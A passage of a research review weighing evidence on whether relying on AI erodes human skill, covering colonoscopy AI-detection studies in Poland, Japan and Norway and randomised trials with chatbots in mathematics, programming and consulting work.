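Clinicians seem to rely less on AI drafts when they answer patients' messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a 16-week Dutch pilot in which 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They started 58% of the replies from the AI's draft, but only a quarter of all replies kept more than 10% of its text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians used few of the drafts in real clinics and that almost all drafts needed edits. These figures are also averages, and most come from short trials of a new tool, which gave habits little time to form.

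### A record that would settle the question

To find out whether experienced users miss more, researchers would have to place known errors at random in real work and record who catches them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a version of this called "habituation testing". An evaluator gives reviewers proposals that contain material errors, and blocks the proposed actions before they can do harm. The paper also suggests recording how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them.

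To fairly compare users who approve each action with those who use auto-approve, researchers would have to track each error until the user delivers the work, then count the errors that remain. Someone on auto-approve never sees the permission prompt, so counting rejected prompts would treat an error as missed even if that person found it an hour later while testing the code.

They would also need to test the same users repeatedly from their first sessions, so that they don't mistake the effect of some users leaving for a change in behaviour. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month, on the same version of the model, would help separate the effect of experience from that of better AI. The planted errors would have to be rare, because people who keep finding mistakes have good reason to check more.

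Researchers would need only about 390 users in each group, with one planted error per user, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. Anthropic's test with paid testers was larger than that, but it did not compare new users with people who had worked with Claude for months.

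## Clinicians' unaided performance before and after AI

To find out whether using AI has changed how well experienced professionals work without it, researchers need to measure their performance with the AI switched off and know how well they did the same job before they had it. Logs of work done with AI contain neither measurement. Three colonoscopy studies, in Poland, Japan and Norway, come close to providing both.

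In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while checking the lining on a screen for polyps, above all adenomas. The doctor can usually remove them on the spot. Nobody tells the doctor about a missed adenoma, and any resulting cancer may take years to appear. Hospitals therefore judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a pooled analysis of trials in which computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected polyps on the screen, raised ADR from 36.7% to 44.7%. Detection of advanced adenomas and cancers rose much less, from 11.5% to 12.7%.

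### The fall in Poland

The Polish study is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres installed CADe between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial, then switched it on or off each day according to a random schedule. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with those from AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

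The 19 doctors had between 8 and 39 years of experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was installed, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower following the doctors' exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

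Two related measures did not fall significantly, but only the second is reassuring. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20% drop is about the same proportion as the drop in ADR, but it was not statistically significant because the number varies so much from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was flat, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The adenomas they missed may therefore have been mostly small ones, which are less dangerous. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could not rule out a rise or fall of about half.

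The fall was also uneven. ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which was not significant. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them seen by the women. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so the pattern probably reflects something about those five doctors, their patients or their centres. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few people. The statistical model allowed doctors to start from different rates but seems to have assumed that AI exposure affected them all equally. If the effect varied between doctors, the interval understates the uncertainty.

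Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance in a sample as small as the study's, which included fewer than 100 colonoscopies per doctor. That is a good reason to ignore the results of individual doctors, but a weaker objection to the combined result, because chance variation largely averages out over 1,443 patients.

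### What else changed that winter

All 19 doctors were exposed to AI, so the study had no comparison group. Another change during the same period could have lowered the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

The mix of patients changed slightly after the AI was installed. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so the first change would tend to raise the detection rate and the second to lower it. Age alone can't explain the fall in detection, because the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of these patients and 14.8% of younger ones. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

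The reasons for the colonoscopies are harder to dismiss, because the records gave no reason for 37% of the patients. How often doctors find polyps can vary greatly with the reason. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found a sizeable polyp in more than half of patients under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in fewer than a third of those who came because of symptoms.

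An undetected change in who was referred is plausible because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, less than six weeks after the first centre installed the software. The centres used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients were healthier than the usual ones, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. To explain the whole fall, doctors would have to have found adenomas in only about 14% of the extra patients, half the usual rate, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

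Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the rise from 795 to 1,382 covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the extra ones took up capacity previously used for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The suspension of screening is therefore a stronger reason to suspect a change in patients than a change in fatigue.

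The study had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. These times would have helped because a doctor who withdraws the camera quickly sees less of the lining, but they would not have shown why doctors sped up. Doctors might have done so because of a crowded schedule or because working with the software had made them less careful.

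Zhou also notes that the ADR was low throughout. It was 25.7% across all the colonoscopies without AI, whereas US doctors now have a target of 35%. The results may not apply to doctors who find many more adenomas to begin with.

Finally, the two centres with the highest initial ADRs had the largest falls, of 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A speaker in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* worries instead that AI may harm top performers.

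Regression to the mean can explain why ADR fell more at some centres than at others, but it does not easily explain why the average fell. If luck had raised the rate at some centres and lowered it at others in the first period, the low rates should have risen afterwards. Instead, ADR at the other two centres also fell, by about 1 and 4 points. Luck could still have raised the average in the first period, but the confidence interval already accounts for that.

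### Detection on the days with AI

On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 22.4% on AI-off days and 28.4% before the software arrived. Neither difference from the AI-on rate is statistically significant. Still, the software is supposed to raise ADR, yet ADR was lower after it arrived even when it was on. An explanation of the fall on AI-off days should account for this too.

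The first possible explanation is that the doctors got worse only when working alone, and that with the software on they were as good as any other doctors using it. This fits the data badly unless the software did almost nothing for these doctors. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised ADR by about 20%, which would take the original 28.4% to about 34%. The observed ADR with the software on was 25.3%, with a confidence interval of roughly 22% to 28%.

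If the patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time, detection should have fallen both on days with AI and on days without it. The 22.4% detection rate without AI would then be the new baseline, and a 20% relative increase would bring it to about 27%, which fits the data well.

Exposure to AI could also have made the doctors less vigilant all the time, which would fit the data too. They might leave part of the search to the software when it was on, and so miss adenomas that the software also failed to flag, then search just as casually when it was off and they had no backup. The figure for AI-on days counts against the idea that only unaided work suffered, but it can't show whether the doctors were less vigilant or the patients were healthier.

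### Did the same effect flatter earlier trials?

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such a fall could have made AI look better in earlier trials than it is. Those trials treated colonoscopies without AI as ordinary care and compared them with colonoscopies that used it. But if the doctors in the control group were also using AI on other patients, their unaided work may already have been worse than usual.

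In the Polish figures, the apparent effect of AI depends on the baseline. The rate with AI was 25.3%, which was 2.9 percentage points above the unaided rate after installation (22.4%) but 3.1 points below the rate before installation (28.4%). A researcher who saw only the later period would therefore credit AI with a gain.

The argument applies only to trials in which the control group's doctors were also using AI, and Zhou finds it hard to support without examining each trial's design. In the pooled trials, ADR was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it. If exposure to AI had lowered the unaided rate by about a fifth, the drop seen in Poland, those doctors would have had an ADR of about 46.5% before they used AI, and AI would have brought no improvement over that rate. The Polish result is weak support for this conclusion because it comes from one before-and-after comparison with several competing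 explanations.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps less in ordinary practice than in trials. At Zhou's own hospital, a three-month trial of CADe found an ADR of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, not a significant difference. But this may instead be because doctors ignore the software's marks or already find most of what it would show them. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial in centres where detection was already good, found no significant gain in ADR, and the additional adenomas were mostly tiny. To test the argument directly, researchers could compare trials whose control doctors had never used AI with trials whose control doctors were using it with other patients at the time. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, AI should appear to help more in the second group.

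### Three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a single centre for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it. From 5,717 eligible patients, the researchers matched 2,356 examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Fifty-three doctors performed the colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

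The researchers used cumulative summation, which keeps a running total of successes and failures. A change in a doctor's detection rate changes the slope of the total, so a gradual decline should eventually become visible.

The study found no decline in unaided work. Doctors whose adenoma detection rate (ADR) was at least 25% before the software arrived improved over time, even in rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change. The doctors who improved may have learned from the software, perhaps by noticing the kinds of polyp it marked.

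The doctors may also have improved over the three years without AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise this problem, which applies as much to deskilling as to learning. If the doctors improved by 2 percentage points with AI but would have improved by 4 without it, AI would have harmed them even though their results went up. To separate the effect of AI from other improvement, the researchers would have needed a similar group of doctors who never used it.

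The study is also better suited to finding slow erosion than a sudden drop. If unaided detection fell in the first few weeks and then held steady, the trend over the following three years could look flat, and the findings from Japan and Poland would be compatible. They are harder to reconcile if unaided performance keeps getting worse with exposure, because three years should have been long enough to show the decline.

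An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill doctors. It also notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study did not separate out beginners. The editorial mistakenly attributes the decline in Poland especially to less experienced doctors, but all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

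In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data detected more large adenomas and cancers without the software than with it. They suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial polyps. If so, doctors could miss dangerous growths while using it, even if they kept all their unaided skill.

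Okumura and colleagues report in their *Reply to Henry and East* that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without it and 72 with it. The difference in adenomas is tiny for two groups of equal size. It looks bigger in the reply's percentages (4.6% against 3.0%), but these do not match the number of patients. They may be shares of all the lesions found, in which case the software would lower the percentage just by finding more small polyps.

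The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, though it rests on only 47 cases. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and Okumura and colleagues argue that doctors hardly need software to see lesions of that size. They think the groups more likely differed in some way that the matching missed. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens their study, since an unnoticed difference between patients could affect the unaided detection rates too.

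### Before, during and after AI in Norway

The Norwegian trial was the only one of the three to remove the AI completely. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had CADe, while they used it, and after the researchers withdrew it. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per phase.

Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than ADR. Norway's national quality register uses this measure because it doesn't depend on laboratory results. The measure includes some polyps that are not adenomas and leaves out small adenomas, which are mostly what CADe helps doctors find. The doctors estimated the polyp sizes themselves.

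| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The experienced doctors did no better with the software and not significantly worse after it was removed. Three of them found fewer polyps afterwards than before they had it, and three found more. By then, more patients were coming because of symptoms and fewer for surveillance, which would tend to lower detection. The odds ratio of 0.93 does not adjust for this change, so it may slightly exaggerate any loss.

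However, the lack of benefit may mean that these doctors paid little attention to the software, in which case they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. The trial is good evidence that having the software in the room for several months does not ruin experienced doctors' skills, but weaker evidence about doctors who come to rely on it.

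The inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp rose by 43% with the software on, after adjustment for differences between patients. Their odds returned to roughly the original level once the software was gone.

The group's detection rate in the last phase, 36.3%, was well above the original 31.9% mostly because different doctors did most of the work, so the table is not good evidence that the doctors kept more than half of the gain. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase, and all three had found polyps less often than average before. If every doctor's detection rate had stayed the same, the group's overall rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 takes account of this.

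That figure could still hide a modest loss. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes tend to raise the number of polyps found, and the odds ratio is not adjusted for them. The doctors might also have been expected to improve with experience, since their colonoscopies in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADR stayed level after an initial 300 colonoscopies, so this is less of a concern for some of the doctors.

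All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so their results don't show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start.

### How far the results conflict

| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Okumura and colleagues, Japan | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, grouped by earlier ADR | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
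| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 without AI, plus 734 with it | 2,356 without AI, 2,356 with it | 5,013 over three phases |
| AI use when tested unaided | Still using AI on other days | Still using AI in other rooms | AI removed |
| Period studied | About six months | Three years | Three and a half years in all |
| Measure | Adenomas | Adenomas | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | No significant change |
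| Doctors who never used AI | None | None | None |

News coverage has tended to focus on the Polish result. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, first published on 18 June 2026, two weeks after the Norwegian trial, says that early results are in and "they're not good". It describes the Polish study but not the other two.

Only one of the three studies found statistically significant deskilling, but the lack of a significant result in the other two is not evidence of no effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.89 for the Polish doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so both intervals include 0.8. An odds ratio of 0.8 would lower an ADR of 28% to about 24%, a smaller fall than the one reported in Poland but large enough to matter. If the effect were the same in both studies, a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a probability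 of about 7% that chance alone would produce a gap this big between their results.

The Polish and Norwegian studies may not have measured the same effect. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think this may be why the results differ, and that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. The choice of measure could matter too, because a study that counted only polyps of 5 mm or more would have missed much of the problem if the Polish doctors mainly overlooked small adenomas.

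The Japanese study doesn't easily fit this explanation, since its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. They may have differed from the Polish doctors in training or in how much they relied on the software. Or something other than AI may have caused the fall in the Polish doctors' performance.

The Polish and Norwegian studies disagree but share an author, Yuichi Mori, who has received consultancy fees from Olympus, the maker of the software used in Poland. In a reply to letters about the Polish study, Mori, Budzyń and Romańczyk called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that the field needed high-quality clinical studies to determine whether the effect was genuine. Budzyń and Romańczyk had been less cautious when the study came out, telling GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

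### Lost skill or lowered vigilance

If AI did cause the Polish fall, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, because they kept practising without it. In the period after installation, each performed an average of about 34 colonoscopies without AI and about 39 with it. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits.

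The endoscopists also seem to have kept their ability to steer the colonoscope. They failed to reach the far end of the bowel in 1.2% of unaided colonoscopies after the AI was installed, compared with 0.5% before, a difference of a few patients. Airline pilots similarly kept their manual skills better than their judgement.

Lowered vigilance is a more natural explanation for such a quick change. Doctors who get used to AI assistance may search less actively, and may not fully readjust when working without it. The eye-tracking experiments give this some support, since people's eyes travelled less when CADe was on, but they did not test whether the change persisted after it was turned off.

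In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably points out polyps, doctors might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding which lesions matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

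If the Polish doctors had reallocated their effort in this way, something else should have improved, but there is little sign of that in the data. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same, and ADR was no higher with the software on. However, the researchers did not measure how much of the lining the doctors inspected or how well they classified what they found, so they could have missed an improvement.

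In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest that the harm could be greater than the ADR shows, because the Polish study's ADR left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer and are harder to see. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that deskilling might be more pronounced for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. Nobody has tested this yet.

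The simplest way to separate lost skill from lowered vigilance would be to show doctors short video clips, some with adenomas and some without, before they start using AI and again three months later. The doctors would know they were being tested and so have reason to concentrate. If they recognised adenomas in the clips as well as before but found fewer in real colonoscopies without AI than they used to, the problem would be lowered vigilance.

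Bhuta points out that a doctor can miss a polyp either by failing to notice it on the screen or by failing to bring it into view. Researchers could distinguish the two by having experts and CADe review recordings of unaided colonoscopies. If doctors were missing more polyps that were plainly visible, the problem would be attention or recognition. If fewer polyps were coming into view, doctors might be withdrawing the scope too fast or inspecting less of the lining.

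The speed of recovery would also help distinguish reduced vigilance from lost skill, because vigilance could return within days of removing the software, while a lost skill should take longer to rebuild. The Norwegian trial came closest to testing this, but the experienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after those in the AI phase. A lapse of only a few weeks could easily have been missed in the results for the whole phase. Separate results for the first 20 or so colonoscopies after removal would be more useful, although imprecise with only 13 doctors.

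None of these tests would show that AI was responsible unless some doctors went without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. A trial that assigned some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it would be easier to interpret, because its results would not depend on how quickly the effects of AI wear off. Any change in patients or workload would affect both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, each group would need to perform about 820 colonoscopies without AI at the end of the trial. Detecting a fall to 24% would require about 1,570 per group. Both numbers would need to be higher in practice, because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

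### Beyond colonoscopy

The *Reply to Henry and East* cites another colonoscopy study, a retrospective one by Takasu and colleagues (2025) on AI's benefits and drawbacks. The reply notes that the research so far varies too much in its methods and populations to support a firm conclusion.

Budzyń and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first study in any field of medicine to suggest that exposure to AI might harm outcomes that matter to patients. But the literature search they describe used the terms "endoscopists", "deskilling" and "artificial intelligence", so it would probably have missed a comparable study of radiologists or pathologists.

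The colonoscopy results may not carry over to radiology and pathology. A polyp may be on the screen for only a few seconds, so a brief lapse in attention is enough to miss it. Radiologists and pathologists can look at a scan or slide again, so lowered vigilance might do less damage in their work, though a loss of diagnostic judgement could do just as much.

The mammography experiments don't answer the question either, because they tested radiologists who could see the AI's suggestions, not radiologists working without them months later. To measure unaided performance in routine work, a radiology department would need records from days when the AI was off, as in Poland, and similar records from before it was introduced. It would also have to wait longer for results than an endoscopy unit, which can calculate its ADR as soon as the laboratory has examined the polyps. Radiologists may not find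 out which cancers they missed until patients come back with symptoms or have another scan.

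## Experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

None of the colonoscopy studies included doctors who never used AI. Randomised experiments provide that kind of comparison by assigning people at random to work with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without it. A difference in scores too large to be luck must therefore come from the AI. But these experiments are much further from ordinary work. In the four main trials, people used AI for between a few minutes and a few hours, and no trial tested experienced professionals in their own speciality.

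### A quarter of an hour with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first two experiments, people practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had a sidebar chatbot, based on GPT-5, that already had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the chatbot disappeared and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment had the same design but used reading questions from SAT practice material (the SAT is an American college admissions test). Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

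Participants could skip any problem. The table shows how they did on the last three.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions (305 people) | Never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| | Had AI, then lost it | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Second, fractions (585 people) | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| | Had AI, then lost it | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Third, reading (168 people) | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |
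| | Had AI, then lost it | 76% | 8% | 16% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Among people without AI, this removed those who couldn't do fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it.

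If the group without AI had also lost only 3% of its participants, it would have kept about 38 more people. Participants could be excluded for solving one practice problem in six or fewer. If those 38 people had solved one test problem in six, the group's average would have been about 60% instead of 74%, and the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 17 percentage points to 3.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. They excluded people based on their answers to three easy problems that everyone did before the chatbot appeared, and they lost similar shares of both groups. The gap was 6 points, or 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), which is the most trustworthy estimate for fractions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of trials like these, gives an effect of about 0.42 for all three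 experiments together, but that figure is the result of the reading experiment alone, the smallest of the three.

People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly took answers from it solved 65% of the test problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the people who asked for them may have been better at fractions or more motivated from the start. That was almost certainly true of the 12% who said they hadn't used the chatbot. They solved 89%, far more than the people who never had one, although both groups had worked through the fractions by themselves. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the beginning, but easy problems are a poor way to tell competent people from very good ones.

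### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

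The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference, and several spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Anthropic, which ran the trial, reported that the gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Of all the tests in these experiments, those questions come closest to measuring whether someone could check an AI's work. The engineers without AI got much more practice at fixing errors during the task, because they made more mistakes, including mistakes about the concepts on the quiz, and had to work out how to fix them.

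The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, which is about 25% lower, not "17% lower" as Anthropic describes it and later papers repeat. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, a large effect, but with 52 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
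|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

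The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, slightly more than the engineers who had no AI. The lowest scores came from people who relied on the AI to find their mistakes, which is the programming skill a supervisor of AI most needs.

But the engineers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good conceptual questions may have already understood enough to know what to ask, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been the most confused. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of skill in elite programming, notes that the trial identifies the average effect of having AI, but that the comparison between ways of using it is only descriptive. The groups are also tiny, and the best score in the table comes from a group of two people.

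### School mathematics with two kinds of AI

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the difference between answers and hints, because they decided which students got which. They worked with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

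The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes used their notes and textbook, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that gave answers. The rest used a guided version of the chatbot. The researchers gave this version the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but never the full answer.

Students with the answer-giving chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the guided version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

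The 17% fall here is 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, from a low starting score, so it is not comparable with the 17 in the programming trial. It amounts to about 0.19 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the effect on the programmers. The confidence interval for the fall runs from about 3% to about 30%.

### How a good practice score can hide a poor exam

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the textbook group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Adding the effects to those averages gives the following scores out of 100.

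| Practised with | Practice | Exam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 | +3.7 |
| Answer-giving AI | 42.1 | 26.7 | −15.4 |
| Guided AI | 64.5 | 31.7 | −32.8 |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores and had time to give one class extra lessons would pick the textbook class, which scored 13.7 points lower in practice than the class with answer-giving AI. On the exam, though, the textbook class scored 5.4 points higher. The teacher would also find it harder to spot struggling students within a class, because both chatbots narrowed the spread of marks in practice but not on the exam.

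The drop from practice to exam is also a poor measure of how much students learned. The guided class fell by 32.8 points, more than twice as far as the class with answer-giving AI, yet it did about as well on the exam as the textbook class. People who lose a useful tool will do worse than they did with it, however much they have learned, so a shortfall in learning can be detected only by comparing them with people who never had the tool.

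The guided AI therefore seems to have avoided most of the harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores, but it had no detectable benefit on the exam, where the confidence interval for its effect runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, 2026). The researchers think more advanced tutors might improve learning.

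The students didn't notice the problem. Those who used the answer-giving chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used the guided version thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Copying, or learning the AI's mistakes

The answer-giving chatbot was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answer to each practice problem. Students could have done badly on the exam because they had learned its errors, which would be mis-skilling. If so, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched practice problems where the chatbot's reasoning tended to be wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no significant sign of this.

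It seems more likely that students copied the chatbot's answers. Most conversations with the answer-giving chatbot included a request for the answer or a bare restatement of the question. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. High school students should be able to catch arithmetic errors, so they either didn't check the chatbot's work or didn't check it well.

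These errors complicate the comparison between the two chatbots, because the guided version both withheld answers and had the correct ones. For problems that the answer-giving chatbot never got wrong, the researchers estimate that it raised practice scores by 36 points, about as much as the guided version did. The estimated loss on the matching exam problems was 3.5 points and was not statistically significant. Current models seldom get school mathematics wrong, so students who copy from them would score even higher on practice problems than these students did. It is less certain that they would lose as much on an exam.

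### Consultants doing data scientists' work

Adults at work may care less about learning a skill than about finishing the job. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to do data science with or without ChatGPT in spring 2024. Only 487 finished. Each consultant had a short training session and then two of three tasks, with 90 minutes per task: cleaning data with Python code, judging statistical analyses and predicting the results of football matches. Those without ChatGPT could search the web and use the sites where programmers usually look for help.

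The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve any of them alone. The consultants who used it still scored 49 percentage points higher than the others on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. In coding, they came within 14 points of BCG's own data scientists, who had worked without AI, while the consultants without ChatGPT were 63 points behind the data scientists.

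Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including one about filtering data in Python and one about the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The two groups did about equally well.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that people retained little or no knowledge once ChatGPT was gone, but their result supports only the weaker claim that consultants with ChatGPT learned no more than those without it. Unlike the programmers, they showed no sign of having learned less. Nobody had answered similar questions beforehand, so it isn't clear whether both groups learned something or neither did. The test also had only five questions, one of them about coin tosses, and could easily have missed what people learned in three hours.

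ChatGPT may have done no harm because the tasks were so hard. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, and no one without ChatGPT got the coding task entirely right. They might therefore have learned little even without ChatGPT, like the students in the INSEAD Knowledge experiment who asked for help with problems beyond their ability.

Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. After the tasks, the researchers showed them several problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. For the four it could not solve, consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. Someone who overestimates an AI has less reason to check its work. In this trial, though, consultants who were overconfident about ChatGPT at the start gained only slightly less from using it, so their overconfidence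 did little harm to their work.

A manager who saw only the finished work would have had reason to be pleased. BCG's answer to whether generative AI could expand what its workers can do was "an unequivocal yes", which is correct as long as the workers keep the tool. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Nature that there is now a "very odd disconnect between performance and learning", because people can borrow skills from the AI without developing them.

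### Trials that found a benefit

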